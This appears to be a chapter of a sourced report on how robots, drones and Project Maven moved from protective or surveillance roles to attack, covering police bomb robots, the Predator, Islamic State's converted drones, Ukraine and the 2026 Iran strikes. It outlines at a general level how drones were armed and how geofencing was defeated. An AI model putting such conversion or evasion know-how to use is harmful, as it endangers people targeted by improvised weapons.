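Two years after Dallas, police in a town of 1,200 people used a robot to deliver an explosive to an occupied house. The Bangor Daily News reconstructed the event from police reports that the occupant's lawyer had shared. The occupant, Michael Grendell, 61, had been behaving strangely for months. On 27 June he shot at a close friend's truck and house. The friend called the police the next day. He told them that he wanted help for Grendell and had feared they would shoot him.

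State police surrounded the house that afternoon and spent the night trying to talk to Grendell. At 5.15 the next morning they drove an armoured vehicle up to the house and broke a window to see inside. He started shooting, and fired now and then for about four hours without hitting anyone. At about 8.20 the officers on the scene learned of a new plan to have a robot carry in an explosive and bring down a wall so that they could see where he was.

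Grendell shot the robot as it reached a window. The police had already decided to detonate the explosive even if he shot the robot, and they set it off at 9.20. The whole house collapsed. Grendell climbed out of the rubble and picked up a rifle. When he did not obey orders to drop it, officers shot him in the face and torso, but he survived.

Dixmont differs from Dallas in that the police meant to expose Grendell. But to reduce the danger to their own people, they tried to place the explosive inside a house they knew was occupied. Grendell's lawyer believes the blast would have killed his client if the robot had got any closer. The head of the state police, Colonel John Cote, called the explosives a last resort and said Grendell's gunfire had forced the police to use them. He did not explain how the police reached the decision or whether they had expected the house to fall.

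Maine's attorney general investigates whether police were justified in using deadly force, but not whether they could have avoided it. According to the Bangor Daily News (2024), the office has never ruled against an officer. Grendell sued eighteen members of the state police and one member of the attorney general's staff, and asked the court to bar the police from bombing or shooting another citizen (Bangor Daily News, 2019). According to iNFOnews, he argued that the police had not waited for a negotiator trained in mental-health crises and had no proper warrant to use a bomb.

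His lawyers sought $120 million, but Maine caps awards against government bodies at $400,000, and he settled for that amount (Bangor Daily News, 2022). The settlement compensated him poorly for a destroyed house and ended the case without a judgment on whether police may send a bomb into an occupied home.

### Decisions made in minutes

The Dallas officers had about twenty minutes to form a plan. In Dixmont, the explosion came an hour after the officers heard of the plan. In both places the people who approved the new use worked alongside the people who proposed it, and the later reviews examined whether force was justified rather than the robot. Improvisation in an emergency usually gets past an institution's safeguards this way, because the purchase review takes place years before the new use is proposed and the inquiry begins only after someone has died.

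The two cases also fit the theory that an earlier purchase makes a later step easier. Brown said that his department had paid 151,000 dollars for its robot in 2008. Turning it into a weapon required no new budget or vote. MuckRock, however, reports that the robot came from the surplus programme. The difference matters because the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress could attach conditions to surplus robots, and those conditions would not apply to a robot that a city bought itself.

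Low cost cannot be the whole explanation, however, because hundreds of other departments could have done the same for the same price. Blair expected some to follow. The Future of Life Institute's contributor thought that years might pass before anyone did, and so far that forecast has held up better. More than ten years later, Dallas remains the only widely reported case of American police deliberately killing someone with a robot. The police in Dixmont, Maine, might have been imitating it in a milder form, but no public record shows that they had Dallas in mind. The attention Dallas received may have made police chiefs cautious, as it did San Francisco's supervisors, who authorised lethal robots in 2022 and withdrew the permission a week later.

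### Ukraine's ground robots

Ukraine's army uses ground robots far more than any police force does. *Ukraine's Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month* (Kabachynskyi, 2026) reports 2,931 missions in November 2025 and 7,495 in January 2026. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted 25,143 missions in August and about 112,000 since the start of the year (*Robots at work*, 2026).

Most of these robots carry ammunition, water and food to the front and bring wounded soldiers back, along routes where drones and artillery would probably hit a person or a truck. Evacuating the wounded is plainly protective. Carrying ammunition is harder to classify, because it keeps a driver out of danger but also helps a gun to fire. By the definitions used here it is not offensive use, since the robot neither applies force nor selects a target, but it is not bomb disposal either.

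It is uncertain how many ground robots are used in combat. Tencore, a Ukrainian company, has delivered more than 4,000 ground robots. In Rozouvan (2026), *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*, a Tencore executive says that "a very small number" of them have combat roles, and that combat missions are growing every month. If that meant one in a hundred, more than forty robots from Tencore alone would have combat roles.

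Ukraine's official figures do not make clear how many robot missions were combat missions. The Ministry of Defence's *Over 7,000 missions in January* counts combat and logistics together, but the ministry's later list gives 7,511 missions for that month and describes them all as logistics and evacuation. The March figures have the same problem. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s robot army is exploding in size* (2026) reports more than 9,000 combat and logistics missions, while the later list gives 9,072 and includes no combat. Either there were too few combat missions to change the total, or officials relabelled the same total.

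Tencore's main model, the TERMIT, is a transporter that can carry several kinds of weapon. Some leave the company with a remotely operated gun or grenade launcher from a partner firm, and the army adds weapons to others itself. The executive says Tencore sometimes learns from videos that a robot has a different weapon from the one delivered. Tencore supports arming its robots, unlike the firms that pledged in 2022 not to weaponise theirs, but it may still not know which weapons they carry.

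Armed robots have already taken over some infantry work. The Lowy Institute reports that one with a machine gun held a position for about 45 days. Small Wars Journal describes a ground robot costing $10,000 to $30,000 that held terrain that would otherwise have needed infantry, though batteries and ammunition limit what these robots can do. Andriy Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, believes robots could cut the need for front-line infantry by up to 30 per cent by the end of 2026.

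A country fighting off an invasion has good reason to mount a gun on a robot cart if the alternative is to put a soldier in the trench. In Ukraine, the change in threat explains the arming of robots more than a gradual slide from protection to attack does. The government made the change openly and counts the missions, though badly. Protective uses have also grown. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said early in 2026 that evacuation by robot had been sporadic only six months before.

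### How often police robots kill

Dallas is one event, and calculating a rate also requires the number of robots and their years in service. Nobody has a full count of American police robots, but partial counts allow a rough range.

A low estimate is 450 robots, one for each accredited bomb squad. Police Magazine reported that there were more than 450 of these squads and that each had to own a robot by 2009. A higher estimate adds the 987 surplus robots to the makers' own figures. Northrop Grumman confirmed that more than 1,100 of its Remotec robots were in use across the country, according to WGBH, and the president of RoboteX told ABC News that more than 800 police departments used its model. Counting one robot for each of those departments, the total is about 2,900. Some of the surplus robots may also be in the makers' figures, but 735 of them are models from two other companies, Exponent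 and iRobot. Subtracting the other 252 to avoid double counting leaves about 2,600.

The calculation assumes that the fleet stayed the same size for the seventeen years from 2010 to 2026.

| Fleet | Robots | Robot-years | Known killings per 100,000 robot-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot per accredited bomb squad | 450 | 7,650 | 13 |
| Surplus robots plus two makers' figures | 2,600 | 44,200 | 2 |

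At these rates, a department that kept one robot for twenty years would have a chance of between 1 in 380 and 1 in 2,200 of using it to kill. These odds are rough, partly because police had fewer robots in 2010 than in 2016 and probably have more now. The underlying rate is also hard to estimate from a single event. If the true average were five killings in such a period, there would still be a 4 per cent chance of seeing one or none. If it were one killing in twenty such periods, there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing any. Allowing for both chance and uncertainty about the number of robots, the true rate could be anywhere from about one killing in 1,500 robot-years to one in 900,000.

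Years in service may also be the wrong measure, because a robot in storage has no opportunity to kill. If twenty times a year, nationwide, police with a robot at hand had legal grounds to kill a barricaded gunman but no clear shot, there would be 340 opportunities in seventeen years, and one killing would be a rate of 1 in 340. The twenty is invented, and nobody publishes the real number. That number would be more useful than the size of the fleet for judging whether police use the robot to kill when they could.

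The count of killings is probably close to complete, since a death by police bomb is hard to hide. Uses of lesser force are harder to count. WGBH reports that police have also used robots offensively to set off tear gas and pepper spray. A 2011 case in Tennessee became known nationally because a mobile home burned to the ground after officers sent in tear gas by robot, though the suspect escaped unharmed. The Dixmont case is known in such detail because Grendell lived, hired a lawyer and had police reports to share. A robot that ended a standoff quietly with gas would have left little more than a line in a local police log.

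Cases in which commanders decided against using a robot to kill are the least documented. The public learned of Brown's decision in Dallas because he announced that he had approved the robot. A chief who rejected the same proposal and told the negotiator to keep talking would have had nothing to announce. If departments logged every proposal to use a robot against a person, including those that commanders turned down, researchers could tell how often commanders refused and whether written policies influenced them.

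## Case histories of surveillance drones fitted with weapons

The U.S. Air Force took more than a year to put missiles on the Predator, a drone it had bought to carry cameras. Researchers have since obtained many of the memos, e-mails and test reports left by the officials who argued over it. The Dallas police, by comparison, decided to kill with a robot in about twenty minutes and left few records of the decision.

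### A camera over the Balkans

In early 1993 President Bill Clinton complained that neither the armed forces nor the intelligence agencies could find the Serb guns shelling civilians in Sarajevo. According to the National Security Archive's *Predator* (2014), a collection of government documents, the Pentagon responded by ordering a drone that could fly 500 miles, watch a place for 24 hours and send pictures back by satellite. The Californian company General Atomics first flew the Predator in July 1994, and by 1995 it was in use for surveillance over Bosnia.

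Finding guns is close to choosing targets, but the aircraft carried only sensors, and many officials wanted to keep it that way. *The Story of America's Very First Drone Strike* (Woods, 2015) quotes Major General George Harrison, who had run the Air Force's testing centre, as saying that the Pentagon and the CIA strongly resisted arming any surveillance aircraft. They thought a weapon would distract crews from their main job. In 1996 Congressman Curt Weldon proposed spending $10 million to test guided weapons on drones, but the Pentagon objected and Congress dropped the idea.

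Thomas Cassidy, who ran the manufacturer's aircraft business, told Whittle (2011), for *Predator's Big Safari*, that he had expected to arm the Predator from its earliest days. Its wings already had attachment points that could take light weapons. The missile could therefore be seen as a departure from the purpose in the Pentagon's requirement or, from Cassidy's point of view, as a delayed feature.

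During NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, commanders watching Predator video could see Serbian tanks but could not describe their positions well enough for pilots to find them. On 14 April the Air Force gave Big Safari, an office that modifies aircraft quickly and with little paperwork, three weeks to fit the Predator with a laser that marks targets for other aircraft. On 2 June a Predator crew followed a Serbian military vehicle to a building and marked the building with the laser. Another aircraft then dropped a 500-pound bomb on it.

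By the definitions used here, the Predator entered offensive use that day, because its crew directly selected a target for force. It first fired a missile in combat two years and four months later. After the war, the Air Force removed and stored the lasers because they were not part of the Predator's official requirement. General John Jumper, who had suggested the laser, was furious when he discovered this on taking over Air Combat Command in February 2000.

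### The decision to add a missile

On 1 May 2000 Jumper's command announced that the original idea of the Predator as a reconnaissance aircraft "no longer applies", and called arming it "the next logical step". Weldon had used the same phrase in 1996. The phrase makes a large change sound small, much as comparing each flight with the last one did for the space shuttle engineers in Vaughan's study. But Jumper's staff also named the original purpose and rejected it in writing, so they did not drift away from it unnoticed.

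Jumper later explained to the Senate his reasons for arming the Predator. In Kosovo, its crews had seen Serbian forces who were killing civilians, but the crews could not pass precise positions to armed aircraft in time. This is a serious protective reason for an offensive capability.

Woods attributes the arming of the drone to the hunt for Osama bin Laden after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in 1998. The documents favour Whittle's account, in which Jumper wanted to hit moving targets like those he had missed in Kosovo. Jumper announced his plan to arm the drone nearly two months before CIA director George Tenet agreed even to unarmed flights over Afghanistan. The hunt for bin Laden better explains the hurry that followed.

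In June Jumper chose the Hellfire, an Army anti-tank missile weighing about 100 pounds. Officers estimated that fitting it to the Predator would cost $485,000, when one Predator cost about $3 million. The price was low because the Air Force had already bought the drone, just as the city had already bought its bomb robot. In July Jumper ordered both a quick demonstration and a more careful one, with $3 million for the two.

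### Objections over money and a treaty

Air Force lawyers raised the first obstacle: the law required congressional leaders to approve the new project because earlier budget requests had not mentioned a missile. In late August the lawyers forbade engineers to work on the hardware until the leaders gave their approval, which they did in September.

The second obstacle, which took longer to overcome, was the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched cruise missiles with ranges from about 300 to 3,300 miles. Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator* explains that the treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and covered those that deliver weapons. An armed Predator fit this definition fairly well, and the State Department's lawyers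 concluded that it would be illegal. Jumper wrote to the Air Force's chief of staff that their opinion must not be allowed "to stand or to ripen".

The engineers could not attach a missile to a complete aircraft while the question was open, so they took a Predator's wings off, laid them on sawhorses and wired the launcher to the fuselage. Lopez reported in the trade press that flight tests planned for 17 November would probably be delayed. The project was on hold from 17 October to 22 December.

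Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, made the argument that ended the wait. He had been a State Department official when diplomats negotiated the treaty. He pointed out that a cruise missile contains a warhead, while the Predator was an aircraft with landing gear, designed to return. This is a reasonable reading of a treaty about missiles. But Clarke was also the leading advocate of sending Predators after bin Laden, and Pentagon committees then cleared the tests. Nobody outside the interested agencies ruled on the State Department's objection.

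The U.S. Department of Defense's *Compliance Certification of Predator Tests and the DARPA/USAF X-45A* (2000), signed on 21 December, required a review of any further changes that could raise treaty concerns, such as a plan to base armed drones in Europe. Censors removed the legal reasoning from the released copy, so historians know that Clarke made his argument but not how much the committees relied on it. The committees' job was to decide whether the aircraft broke a treaty, not whether it should hunt individual people.

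### Tests with two audiences

On 23 January 2001 the team chained a Predator to a concrete pad on a Californian mountain and fired a Hellfire without a warhead at a tank three miles away, hitting the turret. The team first launched a Hellfire in flight on 16 February, and first launched one with a live warhead on 21 February, from 2,000 feet. FlightGlobal reported the results, and General Atomics issued a press release. By the end of May the team was firing from 15,000 feet.

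The CIA paid for a mud-brick building modelled on bin Laden's house near Kandahar, and crews fired Hellfire missiles at plywood figures inside it. The Hellfire was made to pierce armour, so it went through the wall and buried itself in the ground, and would probably have left people in the room alive. The team began asking the Army how to make it throw out more fragments.

On 11 July the Air Force told ten members of Congress that it was moving another $2.275 million to finish the demonstration and develop tactics. According to the National Security Archive, the real purpose was to have armed Predators ready for a mission to kill bin Laden. The new payload was public knowledge, but the target was kept secret even from most members of Congress.

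### Who would fire

The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks of September 2001, described a dispute over who should control the armed drone's weapons. CIA director George Tenet wanted to know what the chain of command would be, who would take the shot, and whether the country's leaders were comfortable with the CIA doing this outside military control. When two of his senior officials said they would happily fire, Tenet was appalled and told them that neither they nor he had the authority to do so.

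On 1 August 2001 the deputy heads of the agencies concluded that the CIA could lawfully kill bin Laden with a Predator, because the strike would be self-defence and so would not breach the presidential ban on assassination. They left their superiors to decide who would authorise a strike, who would fire and who would pay. The superiors met on 4 September, a week before al-Qaeda's attacks. They discussed which agency should have the authority, and agreed that the armed Predator was needed but not ready.

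On 7 October, the first night of the war in Afghanistan, an Air Force crew working from the grounds of CIA headquarters followed by drone a convoy thought to carry the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar. After he went into a building, the crew fired at a vehicle outside it, killing men they took to be his bodyguards. Omar escaped.

The first strike took place after months of legal work on whether the CIA could kill with the drone, but without a clear answer to who was in charge of the strike. Whittle writes that General Tommy Franks, who commanded the war, ordered the shot. The two generals running the air campaign from Saudi Arabia told Woods that nobody had consulted them, though they had jets with 1,000-pound bombs two minutes away. One of them, David Deptula, still thinks it is uncertain who gave the order, and The Intercept (2015) describes conflicting orders from the CIA, the Air Force, Franks's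 command and the White House.

Over time, the Air Force got its own armed drones, while the CIA kept others for secret strikes outside declared war zones. The two could also share a strike. In Yemen in November 2002, according to Woods (2012), a CIA drone found the target and the military gave the final permission to kill.

In December 2001 Jumper, by then the Air Force's chief of staff, approved a requirement to arm every Predator. According to the website *General Atomics RQ/MQ-1 Predator*, the aircraft's name changed from RQ-1 to MQ-1 in February 2002, with M for "multi-role" replacing R for "reconnaissance". The U.S. Air Force's fact sheet *RQ-1/MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (Retired)* lists attack and armed reconnaissance as the primary mission, with ordinary surveillance done in the remaining time.

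Soldiers still used the Predator's cameras to protect people after the drone was armed. In early 2002 an Army warrant officer, Christopher Manuel, watched its video on a portable receiver during a raid in Afghanistan. He saw that the people running from the building were women and children, and stopped American soldiers from shooting at them.

The Council on Foreign Relations found that before the first armed drone strike, many officials worried about where such a cheap and safe way to kill would lead. It later counted about 400 strikes outside battlefields, which had killed nearly 3,000 people.

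### Consumer drones as bombers

Islamic State, the armed group that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, bought hobbyist camera drones and at first used them to scout, make propaganda films and guide suicide drivers through the streets. To turn a drone into a bomber, its members fixed a plastic tube underneath and added a small motor to release a grenade. Rassler (2018), in *The Islamic State and Drones*, traced components to at least 16 companies in at least seven countries.

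Forms that Iraqi troops captured in Mosul show that in 2015 Islamic State was planning to use drones as weapons. Drone operators used the forms to tick the type of mission, and the options included "bombing" and "explosive plane". In October 2016 explosives hidden in one of the group's drones killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. By the spring of 2017 the group was dropping bombs from drones 60 to more than 100 times a month. General Raymond Thomas, who commanded American special forces, recalled a day when 70 drones were in the air and his side could respond only with rifles and machine guns.

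ISIS's claims about its drone attacks are hard to check. *Use of weaponized drones by ISIS spurs terrorism fears* (Bangor Daily News, 2017) reports that the group claimed to have killed or wounded 39 Iraqi soldiers in one week. Military officials believed the bombs killed a little over a dozen people in all. Both figures may be roughly right, since small grenades wound many more people than they kill, and a surgeon in Mosul estimated that his hospital alone received ten people a day with drone injuries. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research institute at the U.S. Military Academy, warns that the group's videos leave out the drones that soldiers shot down and the bombs that missed.

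### What DJI did

Many of these drones came from DJI, a Chinese company and the largest maker of consumer drones. Its software had included no-fly zones since 2013, mainly to keep customers away from airports. With this feature, called geofencing, the drone compares its satellite position with a map and does not enter certain areas. DJI did not think of geofencing as a weapons control. It said strict geofencing was usually "the wrong approach", and preferred to inform pilots and let them decide.

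In 2017 DJI blocked flights over large parts of Iraq and Syria. The National's *Drone manufacturer updates software to prevent devices being flown in ISIL territory* reported that American specialists had spotted the change in a software update. Gizmodo doubted the block would do much, because simple hacking defeats it and ISIL also flew other brands and homemade aircraft. Rassler heard of fighters who altered the software or covered the satellite receiver with aluminium, though he was not sure these tricks worked.

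Sightings fell to seven in September 2017. By then Islamic State had lost Mosul and most of Raqqa, along with the workshops where it converted the drones, so the decline is weak evidence of the software's effect. Such a block probably stops careless owners but only delays those determined to get around it.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both armies flew DJI drones to watch each other and soon dropped grenades from them. Ukraine asked DJI to block the Russian ones. The company replied that it could block its drones across all of Ukraine, but that this would ground Ukrainian drones too and would miss any drone whose owner had not installed the software update. DJI stopped selling in both countries that April, but volunteers and dealers kept buying the drones elsewhere, and soldiers installed altered software that removed DJI's limits.

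A company that cannot tell an invader from a defender has to treat them the same way. A perfectly enforced ban on combat use would have deprived Ukraine of a cheap defence against a larger army.

Ukraine and Russia have since moved far beyond converting camera drones. Their factories now build small attack drones by the million, many of them derived from racing drones and designed to explode on impact. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in January 2026 that Ukrainian drones had made about 820,000 video-recorded hits in 2025. The government rewards units for recorded hits, which gives them a reason to film every strike and perhaps to overcount. The total includes hits on vehicles, positions and other drones as well as people, and it does not separate converted camera drones from aircraft built as weapons.

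Geofencing has also weakened in peacetime. Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* reports that DJI's software no longer stops its drones from flying over American airports and military bases. Hunterbrook has ties to an investment fund, which may profit from bad news about a company, but the change fits DJI's long-standing view that pilots should decide where to fly.

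### Police drones

In 2015 Rick Becker, a Republican legislator in North Dakota, introduced a bill mainly to make police get a warrant before using drones to gather evidence. It also barred them from arming drones with any weapon, including stun guns and tear gas. After the state's police association objected, legislators narrowed the ban to lethal weapons, and the bill passed.

North Dakota had no law against armed police drones until it banned the deadliest kind, so newspaper reports that it was the first state to legalise them were misleading. However, a total ban had been proposed and the police got it reduced, so the law also made clear to departments which weapons they could consider. Virginia barred its police from deploying weaponised drones at all. Since 2018, federal law has prohibited anyone from flying a drone with a dangerous weapon without the aviation regulator's permission,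 though it is arguable whether this covers weapons meant only to stun or irritate.

Few drones have since been armed for use in the United States. In 2022 Axon, the maker of the Taser, announced a drone that would carry one, but it soon paused the project. In 2025 Florida paid for a trial of school drones that a private company's pilots could fly at a gunman and use to spray him with an irritant.

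Police elsewhere have used drones to deliver less lethal weapons. In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on farmers marching toward Delhi. The United States has no national register of what police drones carry, so similar uses there could go uncounted.

### How long arming took

The intervals depend on which dates count as a system's introduction and first attack. The table uses the dates of each system's first known service and first known use against people or property.

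| System | In service | First attack | Interval | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas bomb robot | 2008 | July 2016 | 8 years | Improvised in an emergency |
| Predator, marking targets | 1995 | June 1999 | About 4 years | Policy change in wartime, later reversed |
| Predator, firing missiles | 1995 | October 2001 | About 6 years | Policy change, partly open |
| Islamic State's camera drones | By 2015 | October 2016 | Under 2 years | Outsiders converted a civilian product |
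| American police drones | About 2010 | No known killing | 16 years so far | Legislators set limits |

Ukraine is omitted because there was almost no delay to measure before surveillance drones were armed. By 2022 the conversion was widely known, and soldiers could copy it within days of receiving a drone. Soldiers improvised at first, and the government then took over and organised the work.

The time between the decision to arm a drone and its first armed use varies even more than the time in service. Jumper chose the Hellfire in June 2000, and a crew fired one in combat less than sixteen months later. The treaty dispute, the only objection that stopped the work for long, took up about nine weeks of that time.

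Averaging the completed intervals overstates how quickly protective machines become weapons, because it leaves out every system that nobody has armed. The intervals were eight years in Dallas, six for the Predator's missile and two for Islamic State, an average of about five years. Adding only the police drones' sixteen years gives three armings in 32 years of service, or one in about eleven years, and each further unarmed fleet would lengthen the estimate. Even this gives police drones far too little weight, because it counts thousands of separate aircraft as one system.

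The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Unarmed and Dangerous* (2020) could confirm that only 12 of the 95 countries with military drones were operating armed ones, though another 22 were acquiring or developing them or had done so in the past. Some of the 12 bought drones already armed, so even fewer had converted a surveillance drone. But the report also explains that unarmed drones help other weapons kill by finding targets and correcting artillery fire. A count of armed drones would have left out the Predator that marked a building in June 1999, because it carried only a camera and a laser.

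## The case of Project Maven, from video analysis to target selection

American drones filmed far more video than anyone could watch. Before Project Maven, Pentagon analysts sometimes examined as little as 4 per cent of it, according to a TechYes interview with the journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about the project. Maven began in 2017 as a way to analyse the rest by computer. In 2026, a system with the same name helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in a single day.

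### What the Pentagon first asked for

Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, created the project on 26 April 2017 with a memo titled *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*. He wanted to turn the Pentagon's data into "actionable intelligence and insights at speed". The team's first task was to supply software for analysing drone video in the war against Islamic State. The software would detect and classify objects and alert an analyst. Work expected the team to fit its algorithms into existing military systems in 90-day rounds, then bring similar tools to other areas of military intelligence.

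A Department of Defense article from that year said that the workforce was overwhelmed by millions of hours of video, and that the software would look for 38 classes of object. Breaking Defense (2017) assured readers that this was not an AI "with its finger on the launch button". The project started with six people, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that its tools reached the war against Islamic State far faster than most military purchases.

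Labelling video selects no target, so it is not offensive use, but Maven was never purely protective because its analysts were serving a military campaign. Manson says that its founders already expected war to move faster than people could think and had a possible conflict with China in mind. Work's memo was narrower than these ambitions. He put lawyers on the steering group and asked for monthly updates, but he did not limit how the labels could be used or name any new use that would require the group to review the project again.

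The promise of non-offensive use came from Google, a contractor on the project. In March 2018 a company spokesperson told reporters that its part in the project was "for non-offensive uses only", while conceding that the military use of machine learning "naturally raises valid concerns". Fortune (2018) reported that the Pentagon was using TensorFlow, Google's free, open-source machine-learning software. Google could describe what it had agreed to supply, but the labels went to military analysts, who decided what to do with them. By March 2018 Maven's algorithms had been in Iraq, Syria and Somalia for about three months, and American forces were carrying out strikes in all three countries.

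### From a label to a strike

Suppose a drone films a white pickup truck on a desert road. In the first step, detection, the software compares the shapes in each frame with thousands of examples that people have labelled, and draws a box marked "truck". The next step, fusion, joins the box to other records of the same vehicle, such as a radar track or an intercepted radio call, and shows that the truck has stopped near three rocket launches.

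In the third step, nomination, the truck goes on a list of things to attack, perhaps with a rank. The fourth step matches the truck to a weapon by finding aircraft that are close enough, have enough fuel, and carry a bomb of the right size. Finally, the system shows the options to a commander, who approves one and sends the order to a crew.

A simple test shows where the purpose changes, which is to ask what else a person could do with the result of each step.

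| Step | Result | Use other than attack |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | "There is a truck here" | Warn a convoy, count traffic, find a lost patrol |
| Fusion | "This truck was near three launches" | Warn a town, move people to shelter |
| Nomination | "Consider attacking this truck" | Almost none |
| Matching | "This aircraft could do it with this bomb" | None |
| Passing to a commander | An order to a crew | None |

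Maven's purpose therefore changed when it was first used to nominate targets. The code that draws boxes around detected objects may have stayed the same, so inspecting only the detection software might not reveal the change.

Errors also matter more from that point. Suppose 1,000 trucks drive around a district and 10 of them carry rocket launchers. The software flags 8 of the 10, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990, which is about 50. Only about one in seven flagged trucks carries a launcher. An officer who is warning a convoy can accept that, because a false alarm only delays the convoy. If the same output were used as a target list, it would include about 50 trucks belonging to farmers and builders.

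Fusion can correct much of this. If nine in ten launcher crews use a certain kind of radio, and only one in fifty other drivers does, keeping only the trucks that match on both counts leaves about seven launchers and one other truck. But this works only when the two sources make their mistakes independently, because agreement between sources that depend on the same old file adds no evidence.

A person can also skip the steps between detection and attack. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on Manson's book, reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. One of the men inside, Barakat, lost his right arm. He told the American broadcaster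 NPR that the three of them were farm workers on their way home from an olive press, and that the other two died. The military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

The software at Barisha only detected an object and alerted someone, as Work had asked in his memo. A person turned the alert into a target within minutes. So Work's first task for Maven was already close to targeting whenever the analyst sat beside someone who commanded helicopters.

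### A new contractor and a wider job

Google left the project in 2018 after its staff protested. The data-analysis company Palantir took over and built the Maven Smart System, which combines text with feeds from drones, radar and satellites on a single screen. Over several years, the project gradually moved from detection to nominating targets. In 2024 an American official publicly described using computer vision "to identify where there might be threats", and added that Maven had become "exceptionally critical to our function". According to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, this was apparently the military's first public statement that it had used AI in individual strikes.

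Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave the fullest official description of Maven at a Palantir conference in March 2026. According to his account, reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders used to consult eight or nine systems but can now find a target, choose how to attack it and start the attack from one. Stanley said that Maven also identifies the unit best placed to strike and proposes routes and munitions. Since late 2024, when the Pentagon added Anthropic's Claude model, users have been able to ask for ranked lists of targets by type, such as missile batteries. After a strike, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

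By then, almost everything on the six-item checklist had changed, except that a person still made the final decision. The 2017 tools detected objects that mattered in the fight against Islamic State, while the 2026 system covered the armed forces, leaders and industry of a large state. Its users included commanders as well as video analysts. Because a person still approves each strike, Maven is not an autonomous weapon system, and a treaty on such weapons that governments discussed at the United Nations in November 2026 would not cover it.

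In 2017 the name Maven referred to a small team working on video analysis, and by 2026 it referred to the software the American military used to plan strikes. Anyone who looked up the project's original purpose would find Work's memo, which is public and was accurate when it was written.

NATO bought its own version of the system for its operational command in 2025. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status that gives a system a lasting place in the budget. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, criticizes the Pentagon for doing so without any rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. The decision was made openly and signed, but by then the system was already supporting a war, so the Pentagon was confirming a use that its forces depended on.

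### The first weeks of the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and the total reached 13,000 within about a month, as O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Klare reports that the White House's count on 8 April included more than 2,000 command posts, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. The commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus puts American strikes at 13,500, almost all supported by Maven.

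An attack rate of one thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long people spent considering each target, because they can choose targets long before attacking them. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that American forces keep lists of fixed sites, such as barracks, which analysts compile over decades and military lawyers examine. Reviewers normally look at each site again in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. On this account, AI mostly helps with targets that are moving or not yet known.

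A careful final check of all 1,000 sites would take about 500 hours at half an hour each, and 32 people working eight-hour shifts could finish it in two days. The half hour is a guess, but even at two hours per site, about 125 people could do the work in the same time. A force able to strike 1,000 places in a day could assign that many. Time pressure better explains mistakes about targets that a system finds and proposes during the fighting, when people may have to decide within minutes.

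Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in March that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". By July, according to O'Connor, he was reporting that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet the war continued. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had mistaken speed and scale for victory. The effectiveness of the strikes is a separate matter from the care taken in them, but the two can be connected, because a command that judges itself by the number of targets it hits has a reason to keep nominating new ones.

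### The school in Minab

On the first day, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor counts 156 dead, including 120 children, while Klare puts the toll above 170. On 7 March President Donald Trump blamed Iran without offering evidence. The next day the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking beside the school, as ProPublica reported.

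The school stood in what had been part of a Revolutionary Guard base. According to The New York Times (2026), the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Satellite pictures then showed that the watchtowers were gone and that the school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. Yet the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, still had the building coded as a military target when it sent its data to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. The preliminary inquiry held the United States responsible. The Washington Post (2026) and Reuters (2026) reported much the same from their own sources.

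Later reporting helped explain why nobody caught the mistake. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier and written a note, but the note went unseen because the systems holding it and the target data were not connected. In July, CNN's sources said that officers had repeatedly ignored warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for "expediency". According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), those warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. If this is right, the software did give at least a general warning, and people overrode it.

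Many early reports blamed a chatbot. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a model like Claude had apparently not played a decisive role, and pointed to the outdated data instead. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and called it "human error in wartime". Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September.

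According to Klare, however, Central Command's preliminary assessment found that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without enough human supervision. He also writes that it is unclear whether AI played any role in the strike, and that human error is the most likely cause. Albergotti's sources instead say the site was on the old list that people had compiled by hand. Only the Pentagon can settle this, because it has the record of how the building came to be listed.

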